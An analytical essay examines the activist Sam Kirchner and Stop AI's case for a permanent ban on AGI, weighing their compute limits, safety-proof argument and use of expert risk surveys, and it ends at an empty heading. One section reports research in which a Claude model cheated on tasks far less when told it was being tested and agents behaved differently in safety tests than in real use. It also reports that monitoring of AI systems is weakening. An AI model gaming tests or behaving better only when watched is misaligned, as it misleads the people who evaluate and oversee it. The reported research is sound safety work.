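# Sam Kirchner's case for a permanent ban on AGI development

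## Who Sam Kirchner is and what Stop AI wanted banned

Sam Kirchner is an activist who in 2024 co-founded Stop AI, a small civil-disobedience group in the San Francisco Bay Area. The group wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means, roughly, AI that is smarter than any human, and companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, say they aim to build it. Kirchner and his colleagues argued that AGI could end human life, that nobody can ever show it to be safe, and that people should therefore never build it. PauseAI, the larger campaign from which Stop AI split, asks only for a halt until developers can build AGI safely.

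Kirchner has a background in mechanical and electrical engineering, according to *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a Techdirt article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of the movement. He worked as an electrical technician and then as a delivery driver, and moved to San Francisco from Seattle. He met Guido Reichstadter through PauseAI. Reichstadter is a jeweller with a degree in physics and mathematics who had taken part in climate and abortion-rights protests. According to Morgan (2026), the two bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, said of their departure, "I kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Kirchner, then 27, went missing on 21 November 2025, at the end of a week in which Stop AI expelled him over an alleged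 assault on another member. He was still missing in July 2026, and nobody in Stop AI had seen him since, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about the goal before Stop AI existed, though Elmore attributes their split to tactics. In February 2024 Kirchner, then campaigning under the name No AGI, protested with PauseAI's American branch outside OpenAI's offices. Elmore told reporters there that she wanted a global pause "until it's safe". VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* quoted Kirchner's reply that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place". He preferred whole brain emulation, the idea of reproducing the workings of a human brain in a computer. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* also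 reported that PauseAI was open to a safe AGI, while No AGI opposed AGI outright.

### The texts and who wrote them

Most of the case survives in documents that no individual signed. The fullest is the "Stop AI Proposal" (the Proposal), which Stop AI wrote in August 2024 and edited in February 2025. In October 2024 the group issued a press release announcing a sit-in at OpenAI's gate. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, quoted it at length in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), credited the wording to an unnamed colleague, and disputed parts of it. For example, he said the release's warning that AGI could arrive that same year made no sense to him. A text issued under the group's name therefore does not necessarily reflect the views of every organiser, including Kirchner.

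Stop AI (2025) put out another release in April 2025 that listed Kirchner and Reichstadter as co-founders. In July it reissued nearly the same text and listed a third co-founder, Derek Allen. The group was tiny throughout. Techdirt repeats a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers.

Few of Kirchner's own words are on record. A Wired report, reposted as *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, quoted a 2024 press release in which he said he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs. Stop AI published a statement under his name for a press conference in November 2025, along with separate statements from his two co-defendants. Television reports such as Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* add a sentence or so from protesters at the scene. By far the longest record was a 74-minute interview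 on the podcast *For Humanity* in October 2024, which the host, John Sherman, deleted after Kirchner disappeared. Weiss-Blatt had kept a copy and quotes from it in Techdirt, but she is a critic and chose the excerpts.

In February 2024 Kirchner praised brain emulation because it "keeps human thought at the forefront of intelligence". Six months later the group declared in its main document, the Proposal, that human thought "should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". The similar wording is decent evidence that he helped draft the Proposal, though it doesn't show who wrote the rest.

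### AGI, superintelligence and the step between them

Stop AI defined AGI as AI that is more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly outperforms all of human intelligence, which the group called a "digital AI god". In its 2025 releases, the group instead used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is less demanding, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still do worse than a skilled human in some domains. The group treated the two definitions as equivalent, and the difference hardly matters for its purposes because it wanted governments to set the limit below both.

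Stop AI believed that AGI would become ASI through recursive self-improvement. Once AI can do AI research, each system can design a more capable successor. The group placed the point of no return, its "metaphorical cliff edge", at the moment when AI can invent new AI better than the best human expert can. In February 2025 it thought this could happen "any moment now" because, it said, AI had reached the 50th percentile of human experts on AI research tasks and OpenAI's o3 model ranked as the 175th best programmer in the world. The group cited a post on X and a Reddit thread for these figures. Even at face value, they fall short of the group's own threshold, since matching the median expert is not the same as outdoing the best one. They do put AI close to that threshold, which was enough for people who believed that a mistake here would be final.

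### What the group wanted banned

The Proposal's central demand is that governments make AI companies shut down everything connected with general-purpose models, destroy the existing models, and never allow another. This would cover any model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the ban would begin well below AGI. The group argues that because GPT-4 can work in many domains and learn tasks that nobody programmed it to perform, such a model could in principle learn to automate AI research, which could quickly lead to ASI. Since each of these steps is only a possibility, the argument supports leaving a margin of safety. It does not show why the margin should begin at GPT-4, which has been widely used without starting this sequence.

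Several further demands would enforce the ban:

- Governments would disband any company devoted solely to general-purpose AI, and the relevant division of any company that does other things as well. In its 2025 releases the group named OpenAI as one company to close.
- They would track computer hardware in the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and cut off any company that tried to build a general-purpose model.
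- The United States would set up a federal agency to protect people from AI. Its members could not profit from AI and would have to understand the technology without help from the companies.

The group's most important condition for the agency was that every member must believe the control problem, keeping the behaviour of an AGI or ASI within limits that humans set, is impossible to solve. This builds permanence into the agency, because even if researchers found a solution, the officials judging it would have been chosen for their belief that none can exist.

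Other demands addressed harms that AI already causes. The group wanted to ban AI-generated images, video, audio and text "entirely", and to destroy all existing content of this kind. It cited faked videos of politicians, sexual images of children and of adults who never consented, scams, and the use of writers' and artists' work without permission. It also wanted to ban the use of AI in mass surveillance and censorship, the open release of large models, and uses where the harm from biased training data outweighs the tool's benefits, such as handling insurance claims. To protect jobs, any profession could vote by majority to keep an AI tool out of its work, even a narrow, single-purpose one.

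When addressing whether it wants to ban all AI, the group answered, "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." That answer does not fit its list of proposed bans. Nobody in the group argued that a generated picture or a biased insurance tool could cause extinction, and the reasons it gave for those bans are fraud, consent, copyright and fairness. These may be good reasons, but they do not depend on the group's argument about extinction, which gives no reason to ban AI-generated text. The answer fits even less well with the group's proposed limit on computing.

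### The compute limit

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. Stop AI first proposed a limit of 10^25 FLOP, which it believed was about what GPT-4 had needed, and wanted governments to immediately destroy any neural network above it. The group correctly noted that such a limit becomes outdated, because as algorithms improve, developers can get the same ability from less computing. It therefore asked for a second limit of 10^12 FLOP, ten trillion times lower, on anything that uses neural networks. It described this as similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which ran at 80 teraFLOPS.

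The comparison confuses a total with a speed. The limit of 10^12 is a total, like the distance a car may cover in its lifetime. Watson's 80 teraFLOPS is a rate, 8 × 10^13 operations in every second. (The group's own list of acronyms expands FLOPS as "Floating Point Operations" and leaves out the "per second".) At that rate Watson would use up the whole allowance in

10^12 ÷ (8 × 10^13) = 0.0125 seconds,

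or 12.5 milliseconds. Treating both numbers as speeds does not rescue the comparison, because Watson would then be 80 times over the limit. A total that did match Watson, say a month of running at full speed, would be about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, some two hundred million times more than the group would allow.

A limit of 10^12 operations is very low. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a network is about 6 × parameters × examples, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. For each example, the computer uses about two operations per parameter to produce an answer and about four to work out how to correct it. A network of 100,000 parameters, which is tiny by present standards, needs about 600,000 operations per example, so it reaches the limit after about 1.7 million examples. Beginners often train a network to read handwritten digits from a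 set of 60,000 images. With a network of this size, a student would exceed the legal limit on the 28th pass through the images. Under the higher limit of 10^25, by the same rule, a model of 100 billion parameters could train on nearly 17 trillion words or fragments of words.

The group said that the lower limit would "allow some innovation of domain-specific AI tools", but on these numbers it would allow almost none that rely on neural networks. The group seems to have partly recognized this. It wanted systems above the limit phased out slowly "to prevent infrastructure collapse", then added that collapse is better than extinction, so a swift phase-out is better than a slow one. It probably misjudged how much room 10^12 leaves because of the Watson comparison. Someone could accept everything else in the Proposal and still set the limit many orders of magnitude higher.

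According to Techdirt, the group's original website used a different figure, warning of recursive self-improvement and doom from any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but the group later dropped that warning. Weiss-Blatt also quotes a since-deleted version of the Proposal that would ban neural networks "on any computer above 10^25 FLOPS" and punish violations with life in prison. The February 2025 text sets no penalty. Like the Watson comparison, the deleted version wrongly applies the number to a computer rather than to a training run. No computer comes anywhere near 10^25 operations a second.

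If the limit applies to training, as the group evidently meant, every model above 10^25 would have to be withdrawn. In the weeks after Kirchner disappeared, Weiss-Blatt put the number of such models in the tens, and it can only have grown since. Their existence does not refute the early warning about 10^23, because the danger may have been real even though it has not yet come about. But by February 2025 the group had named 10^23, 10^25 and 10^12 in turn, which suggests that it had no measured relation between computing and risk on which to base any of them.

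### China and Russia

Stop AI's demands applied to multiple governments, but the group planned to start in the United States. It meant to build a mass protest movement there first, reasoning that all the companies leading the race were there, and then turn to China and Russia. If those governments refused to listen to their people, the group would help the people resist peacefully. "We should be prepared to die in that peaceful resistance," it wrote, and it was already looking for contacts in both countries. It also cited a 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 67% of Americans favoured limits on how powerful models can become, even at the risk of falling behind China. That figure bears on whether American voters would accept the drawbacks of a ban, but not on what China would do.

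A ban in one country does not bind the others, and the group did not really dispute this. It wrote that AGI development, if it continued in China, "is going to cause our extinction". On that premise, an American ban alone could only delay extinction, though perhaps by a good deal if the leading companies are all American. The value of that delay depends on the second stage, for which the group offered little beyond hope: "We have faith that they will want what we want." The Proposal contains no treaty or inspection scheme that would let one government hold another to the ban. Either would have fit naturally with the demand to track hardware like nuclear supplies, since nuclear controls rely on inspectors and export rules that cross borders.

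By November 2025 the group was calling for a "permanent global ban", in a statement reprinted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, so it was at least asking for the worldwide agreement that its argument requires. PauseAI also needs other countries to agree, because a pause in one leaves the rest free to carry on, but its agreement could lapse once AGI was safe to build. Kirchner's ban would have to last for ever and bind governments that do not yet exist, while the computing needed to break it keeps getting cheaper.

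## Why he held that AGI can never be shown to be safe

A ban that lasts for ever needs a reason why no later discovery could justify lifting it. The reason Kirchner's group gave was that nobody will ever be able to show that AGI is safe. Stop AI set out most of the argument in the Proposal, and Stop AI added the point about the burden of proof in its April 2025 press release. Put together, it has four steps:

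1. An AGI might come to want something that leads to human extinction, much as humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct.
2. No experiment can show that it never will.
3. Nobody can undo extinction, so the people building AGI must prove that it is absolutely safe.
4. They cannot prove this, so nobody should ever build it.

The first step requires only that an AGI could be lethal, and the comparison with other species supports that. People have wiped out species by clearing forests for farmland and hunting for food, though they seldom set out to exterminate them. But developers choose the data and training that shape an AGI, whereas the dodo had no such influence on the sailors who killed it. People have also worked hard to save some less intelligent species. The comparison therefore doesn't show how likely an AGI is to be lethal.

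The second step is true, but it applies to every technology. No number of safe lorry crossings can prove that a bridge will never fall. If a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a thousand trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, and a million that it is below 3 in a million. More trials keep lowering this limit but never bring it to zero. People accept the remaining risk with bridges because a collapse leaves survivors who can build a better one.

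The argument therefore depends mostly on its third step, about the stakes. That step is a strong case for caution. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts on average to 80 million deaths, which is more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes, and that leaves out everyone who would have been born later. But the stakes don't justify a demand for absolute safety. Refusing to build AGI is not absolutely safe either, since an AGI might have prevented some other catastrophe, such as an engineered plague. A rule that forbids any chance of extinction would therefore forbid both building AGI and refusing to build it.

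Remmelt Ellen, Kirchner's fellow organiser, offered a more defensible version of the argument. Before anyone builds AGI, he would require only a sound way to guarantee that the long-term risk stays below some "reasonably tiny" threshold. He noted that this is a version of the precautionary principle. A developer could at least in theory satisfy it, but the argument then depends on how likely the harm is, and the four steps don't include an estimate of that.

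### What tests of current models show

The 3/n rule assumes that a system behaves in use as it did in the trials. Unlike bridges, AI models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Most of the evidence for this appeared after Stop AI wrote its texts, and it makes the second step more worrying than the logic alone would.

Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company examined Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge then scored each transcript from an automated audit on a scale of 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared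 with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. These figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of this.

A small experiment suggests that at least one model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting and obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, anyone who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of about five. Fable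 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied how agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description moved the results substantially in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The finding is mildly reassuring about these six models, since the tests made them look worse than they were. It is less reassuring about testing in general, because a tester who doesn't know how a model interprets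 the test's purpose can't tell whether the results make it look safer or less safe than it is.

If tests are unreliable, developers can still watch a system while it works, often by having a second AI review its actions and written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warned that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. The institute also wrote that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

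The institute's findings, which it qualified with "yet", are about present models and methods, whereas Stop AI's second step is about every experiment that anyone will ever run. Researchers can also look inside a model instead of only watching its behaviour, as Anthropic did to get its 43%. Someone who read this evidence could reasonably conclude that nobody should build AGI while relying on today's tests, and still think that better tests are possible.

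### The claim that extinction is more than 99% likely

In its October 2024 press release the group went much further, putting the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. It reasoned that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to extinction. The conclusion does not follow, because an event can have almost any probability even if nobody can prove that it won't happen. For example, nobody can prove that a fair coin won't land heads on all of its next twenty tosses, but the chance of that is only about one in a million.

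Ellen called the step "a reasoning leap", though he excused it as normal for a short press release. He agreed with the figure but supplied his own argument for it. Unlike the group's, his argument does not depend on what an AGI wants. He argued that an AGI would consist of a huge population of parts, including hardware and code. The hardware is made of hard, stable materials, and making and maintaining it requires extreme temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. The parts also vary, because the code keeps changing as it learns and no factory makes two chips exactly alike. In his account, variants that help create the conditions for their own upkeep and copying become more common, as in natural selection. Over time, the whole population therefore pushes the environment towards what machines need, whatever goals the AGI's designers gave it. A control system could in principle counteract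 this, but Ellen held that no such system can track enough of the effects that so many parts have on the world and on each other. Small failures would then build up until the planet was no longer fit for humans.

When he published this on two online forums, the best objection came from a reader who pointed to semiconductor factories. These are complicated and largely automated, and they use dangerous chemicals, but people and machines correct errors before they accumulate and kill everyone inside. The reader added that designers can change which AI variants do well, for example by constraining what systems may do or rewarding those that cooperate, so an argument from evolution could hardly justify 99% confidence.

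Ellen replied that factories are safe for people largely because factories need people to run. If too many workers died, the rest would refuse to come in, and the same is true of the builders, miners and power companies that keep a factory supplied. An AGI able to do all of those jobs would not depend on a human economy, so that protection would disappear, leaving only deliberate control to keep people safe.

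This reply identifies a real difference between a factory and a self-sustaining AGI, and it explains why a good safety record in industry may be a poor guide. But it removes only one of the two things that keep factories safe. To get to 99%, Ellen also has to show that the other, noticing and correcting errors, would fail, and for this he relied on general limits to control. He said he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof. He drew on the reasoning of the researcher Forrest Landry, who had written it in his own formal notation and was working with Anders Sandberg on a simplified mathematical model of the problem. Sandberg proposed representing the AGI and its control system as functions of varying complexity, and examining how hard it becomes to keep the output acceptable as the functions scramble their inputs more thoroughly. Such a model might well show that control gets harder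 as systems grow more complex, but it could not by itself establish whether any real AGI would lie beyond the limit.

### What Roman Yampolskiy's results establish

Ellen pointed to a list of limits to control compiled by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has argued for years that nobody can control superintelligence. Arguments of this type often start from established theorems. Rice's theorem, which came up in the exchange with Ellen, implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. If "never causes human extinction" is such a behaviour, nobody can build a safety checker that works on any AI a company might hand over.

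The theorem sets a real limit, but a narrower one than it sounds, because it only rules out a procedure that works for every program. For example, no such procedure can decide whether a program will ever print the number 7, but anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print 3 will not. Developers only need to build one system that they can check, and the theorem does not rule this out. It doesn't show that they will manage it, though, and today's neural networks are nothing like a one-line program. The reader who raised the factories made a similar complaint about Yampolskiy's list, saying that the typical result on it assumes too much to apply to real systems.

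Yampolskiy is nearly certain of doom, and not only because of the theorems. In an interview with Info-Tech, a research firm, he joked about how many nines to add to his estimate and then gave his reasons: companies are building AGI, superintelligence will follow quickly, and "we have no idea how to control" it. The last reason, which describes what people know today, is an excellent one for not going ahead now. But it does not show that control is impossible, and a permanent ban requires showing that. Yampolskiy does believe this stronger claim. According to the notes for *Ep 233* of the podcast The Great Simplification, he regards controllable superintelligence as a "misguided goal" and thinks that current measures, such as confining an AI to an isolated computer, only gain time.

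### How a small risk adds up

Both Ellen and the press release rely on the idea that extinction will happen *eventually*. Suppose that AGI, once built, has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and that this never changes. The chance that humanity survives n years is then 0.999^n, which falls below 1% when

n = ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 4,600 years.

The risk of extinction is about 9.5% over the first century. It eventually exceeds 99%, as the group said, but that could take as long as most of recorded history.

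Suppose instead that the risk is 1% in the first decade and halves in every decade after that. The total can then never exceed

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%,

however long humanity lasts. The two cases begin almost identically, since 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years. People living through that first decade would have no way to tell from experience which of the two they were in, and yet one leads to near-certain extinction and the other to a 98% chance of survival.

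The 99% claim therefore depends on the risk not falling fast. If the risk were 1% in the first decade, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, the cumulative risk would still eventually pass 99%, but only after something like 10^200 decades, which is too long to matter in practice.

One of Ellen's critics thought the risk would fall quickly after the short period when AGI first became powerful. A capable AGI would have its own reasons to keep its goals from breaking down, the critic argued, and could divide its resources among several independent systems so that the others could restrain any that went wrong. Ellen answered that a system cannot correct effects it fails to detect, and that mutual restraint works among humans, in a democracy for instance, because they all need roughly the same conditions to live. Machines might police each other well and still agree on an environment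 that kills people. This answer explains how the risk might persist, but it doesn't establish that the risk would stay level for thousands of years.

### Why a pause or a regulator would not do

PauseAI's proposed halt would last "until we're sure we can do it safely", according to the full title of *Should we pause AI development* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with the campaign's founder, Joep Meindertsma. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, called for a prohibition until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably and strong public support for building it. Stop AI set no condition for lifting a ban, because it thought that nobody could ever meet one.

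If the group was right that AGI can never be shown to be safe, the choice between a pause and a ban should matter little, because a pause honestly kept until safety was shown would never end. The outcomes would differ only if somebody lifted the pause in the mistaken belief that safety had been shown. This is a reasonable fear. Scientists can reach a consensus without a proof, and companies with a great deal of money at stake would press them to do so. A model that behaved well because it recognised its tests could help persuade them that it was safe.

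The same fear explains why the Proposal would staff its regulator only with people who think control impossible. Stop AI wrote that officials who thought otherwise would "fail to take the appropriate actions" to ban AGI permanently. The fear also explains why ordinary regulation would not satisfy the group. Regulators of aircraft or medicines decide how much risk is acceptable and approve whatever falls below that level. Stop AI thought that no risk above zero was acceptable and that no AGI could reach zero, so a licensing office would have to refuse every application.

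PauseAI could guard against a false finding of safety less drastically by demanding much stronger evidence before it agreed to lift a pause, and it could still change course if that evidence arrived. Someone who prefers a permanent ban has to believe either that control is certainly impossible or that no institution could be trusted to apply a high standard. Stop AI argued that control is certainly impossible. The argument about institutions seems better to me, but the group did not develop it.

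### What never building AGI would cost

Supporters of AGI expect it to cure diseases and help with problems such as climate change. In the Proposal, Stop AI discussed cancer and climate change and answered that it makes no sense to build AGI for such benefits without proof that it will stay safe forever. This argument gives even very large benefits no weight as long as any risk remains, however small.

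The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* the group cites, makes the opposing case. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will die, usually of ageing or disease, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent that. To illustrate with invented numbers how much risk this could justify, suppose a person has 40 years left to live, but would live another 400 if superintelligence went well and die at once if it went badly. Building it would give that person a longer life on average if the chance of it going badly were below 90%, because a 10% chance of 400 years averages out to the same 40 years.

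Few people would accept such a gamble on everyone's behalf, and with good reason. The calculation includes only people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and anyone who gives them much weight will tolerate far less risk. The figure of 400 years is also speculative.

Even if accepted, the calculation is a better argument against a permanent ban than against a pause. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk, and that 20 years of safety research would cut this to 5%. The same person can expect 320 more years of life if developers go ahead now, 400 if they wait (20 years of waiting, then 95% of 400), and 40 if they never build it. But someone with only ten years left would do better if developers went ahead now, so a pause would harm some people too. Bostrom himself thinks that a short pause shortly before full deployment would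 often be worthwhile.

Stop AI could have replied that people can find cures without AGI. Yampolskiy takes this view, and The Great Simplification describes his alternative as narrow tools that solve specific problems without replacing humans. If such tools can provide most of the medical benefits, giving up AGI would mean losing much less than Bostrom's comparison implies. But the Proposal's limit of 10^12 operations would rule out nearly all of those tools too, so the group could not use this reply without raising the limit.

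## Expert estimates and AI companies' own words as evidence

The argument that nobody can prove AGI safe doesn't show how likely AGI is to kill people. On that question, Stop AI relied on researchers, famous scientists and the heads of AI companies. In April 2025 it announced that 2,778 published AI researchers had "estimated that building AGI carries a 19% chance of causing human extinction", and it repeated the figure in July. The 19% figure is real, but it comes from a smaller group of researchers who were answering a different question.

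### Where the 19% comes from

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It offered them $50, and 15% of those it reached took part, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

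Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment would include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about how good or bad the long-run effect would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. None of these questions was about "AGI".

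| What respondents estimated | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run effect, "e.g. human extinction", once such machines exist | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

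Stop AI chose the highest number in the table, attributed the answers of 661 people to all 2,778, and left out disempowerment. The broader question is arguably the best match for a claim about "building AGI", since it assumes that human-level machines exist and almost the whole sample answered it. The mean answer to that question was 9%, less than half of Stop AI's figure, even though "extremely bad" could include outcomes short of extinction.

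A few high answers can also pull the mean well above the median. If five researchers answer 1%, 3%, 10%, 20% and 61%, the median, or middle answer, is 10%, but the mean is 19% because one person's answer makes up nearly two-thirds of the total. The mean is better for calculating expected deaths if every researcher's opinion gets equal weight, while the median better describes a typical researcher. Readers told that researchers "estimated" 19% will probably take that for the typical view, although half of those who answered that question said 10% or less.

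The researchers also disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the same question and compared their answers with the researchers'. The models' answers clustered around 10%, probably because they reflect what people have written. Among the 1,321 researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The wording also affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person would not rate extinction from loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the mean estimate for the loss-of-control question was about three percentage points higher, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely arise by chance between randomly chosen groups. Naming a cause apparently made the outcome seem more probable.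 Grace and colleagues mention a much larger effect in a related study, where college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

Critics of the survey often suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the 5%, but weaker evidence that the figure is about right, since people who have hardly considered a question may say "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace calls the figures rough estimates.

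Stop AI did not need the 19% figure to make its point, because 5% is already a high risk. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, let alone put everyone else on it. But neither figure favours a permanent ban over a pause, and both are far below the group's own claim that extinction is more than 99% likely. If AI researchers are authorities on this risk, their views count against that claim, because nearly all of them think the group has greatly exaggerated the danger.

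### The earlier range and the later surveys

In October 2024 the group had given a range of 14–30%. Remmelt Ellen explained that a colleague took the 14% from the AI Impacts survey and the 30% from a smaller one, *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The 14% matches the mean for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, while the 30% was a median. Ellen objected that combining the two in one range makes no sense. Using medians for both ends would have given 5–30%.

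He also distrusted the smaller survey because its respondents had largely selected themselves. Self-selection can greatly affect results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of a Harvard audience, people who had come to hear about the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a near-identical question before the event.

Ellen's colleague thought the surveys understated the danger, since researchers don't want to believe that their profession will end the world. Ellen replied that the surveys might equally overstate it, because the field has been promoting powerful AI as imminent since 1956. He called asking for such guesses "a lousy epistemic process" and preferred to examine people's reasons.

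AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". Other recent surveys measure different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a loss of over $100 billion could count as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed nobody might qualify.

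AI researchers' opinions show the clearest sign of change on policy. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain. "Slowing or stopping" also covers much milder policies than Kirchner's permanent ban.

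### Hinton's 50% and Yampolskiy's 99.99%

Stop AI also said on an event page that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on AI, puts the chance of AGI causing human extinction at 50%, and that Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. According to the 2025 press releases, which reported Hinton's view more carefully, he saw a 50% chance that AI would *try* to take over within five to twenty years, and was "kind of fifty fifty" on whether humanity would survive.

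An attempted takeover might fail, and a successful one might leave people alive. If half of possible futures included an attempt and a third of those attempts ended in extinction, the risk would be about 17%. That happens to fall within the 10–20% listed for Hinton in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of personal estimates that also lists 99.9% for Yampolskiy, 20% for Yoshua Bengio and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research, so technical distinction evidently does not produce agreement about the risk.

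People can check a weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" by counting how often it rains on days with that forecast. There is no comparable record for human extinction, so we can't tell whether Hinton or LeCun is better at estimating it, and adding another nine to Yampolskiy's estimate would not strengthen the case. The estimates do show that some of the people who know the technology best are seriously worried, including some who work on it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). That is a good reason to look at his arguments.

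### "Knowingly risking everyone's lives"

Stop AI accused OpenAI of "knowingly risking everyone's lives". To show that the company knows of the risk, the group twice quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Altman said "lights out for all of us" in a January 2023 interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, while describing the best and worst outcomes he could imagine for AI. The press releases correctly present the quote as his worst case. It shows that he considered extinction possible, but not how likely he thought it was.

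The other quotation is much weaker evidence. On stage at a technology conference in June 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Ellen calls the line his "signature joke". The group offered it ten years later as proof that industry leaders "are actively saying" AI could end humanity. Both releases also cite the wrong source for it, the AI Impacts survey, probably because somebody pasted the same link twice.

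Better evidence was available. In May 2023 Altman signed a public statement, quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More appeared in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they asked for tools to slow their own work down. Hype is a poor explanation for that request from so many employees, although some critics regard talk of doom as a form of hype for the industry, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes.

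So the word "knowingly" is fair, but that doesn't settle whether the risk is justified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman defends the company by saying it exists to help the technology go slightly better than it would without OpenAI, and that people must keep control of it forever. If somebody will build AGI anyway, a careful developer might reduce the danger by getting there first. But joining a race also speeds it up, and OpenAI is not a neutral judge of which effect is larger. Closing every such project at once, as Stop AI demands, would remove the excuse if other countries did the same.

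### Jobs and the promise of a basic income

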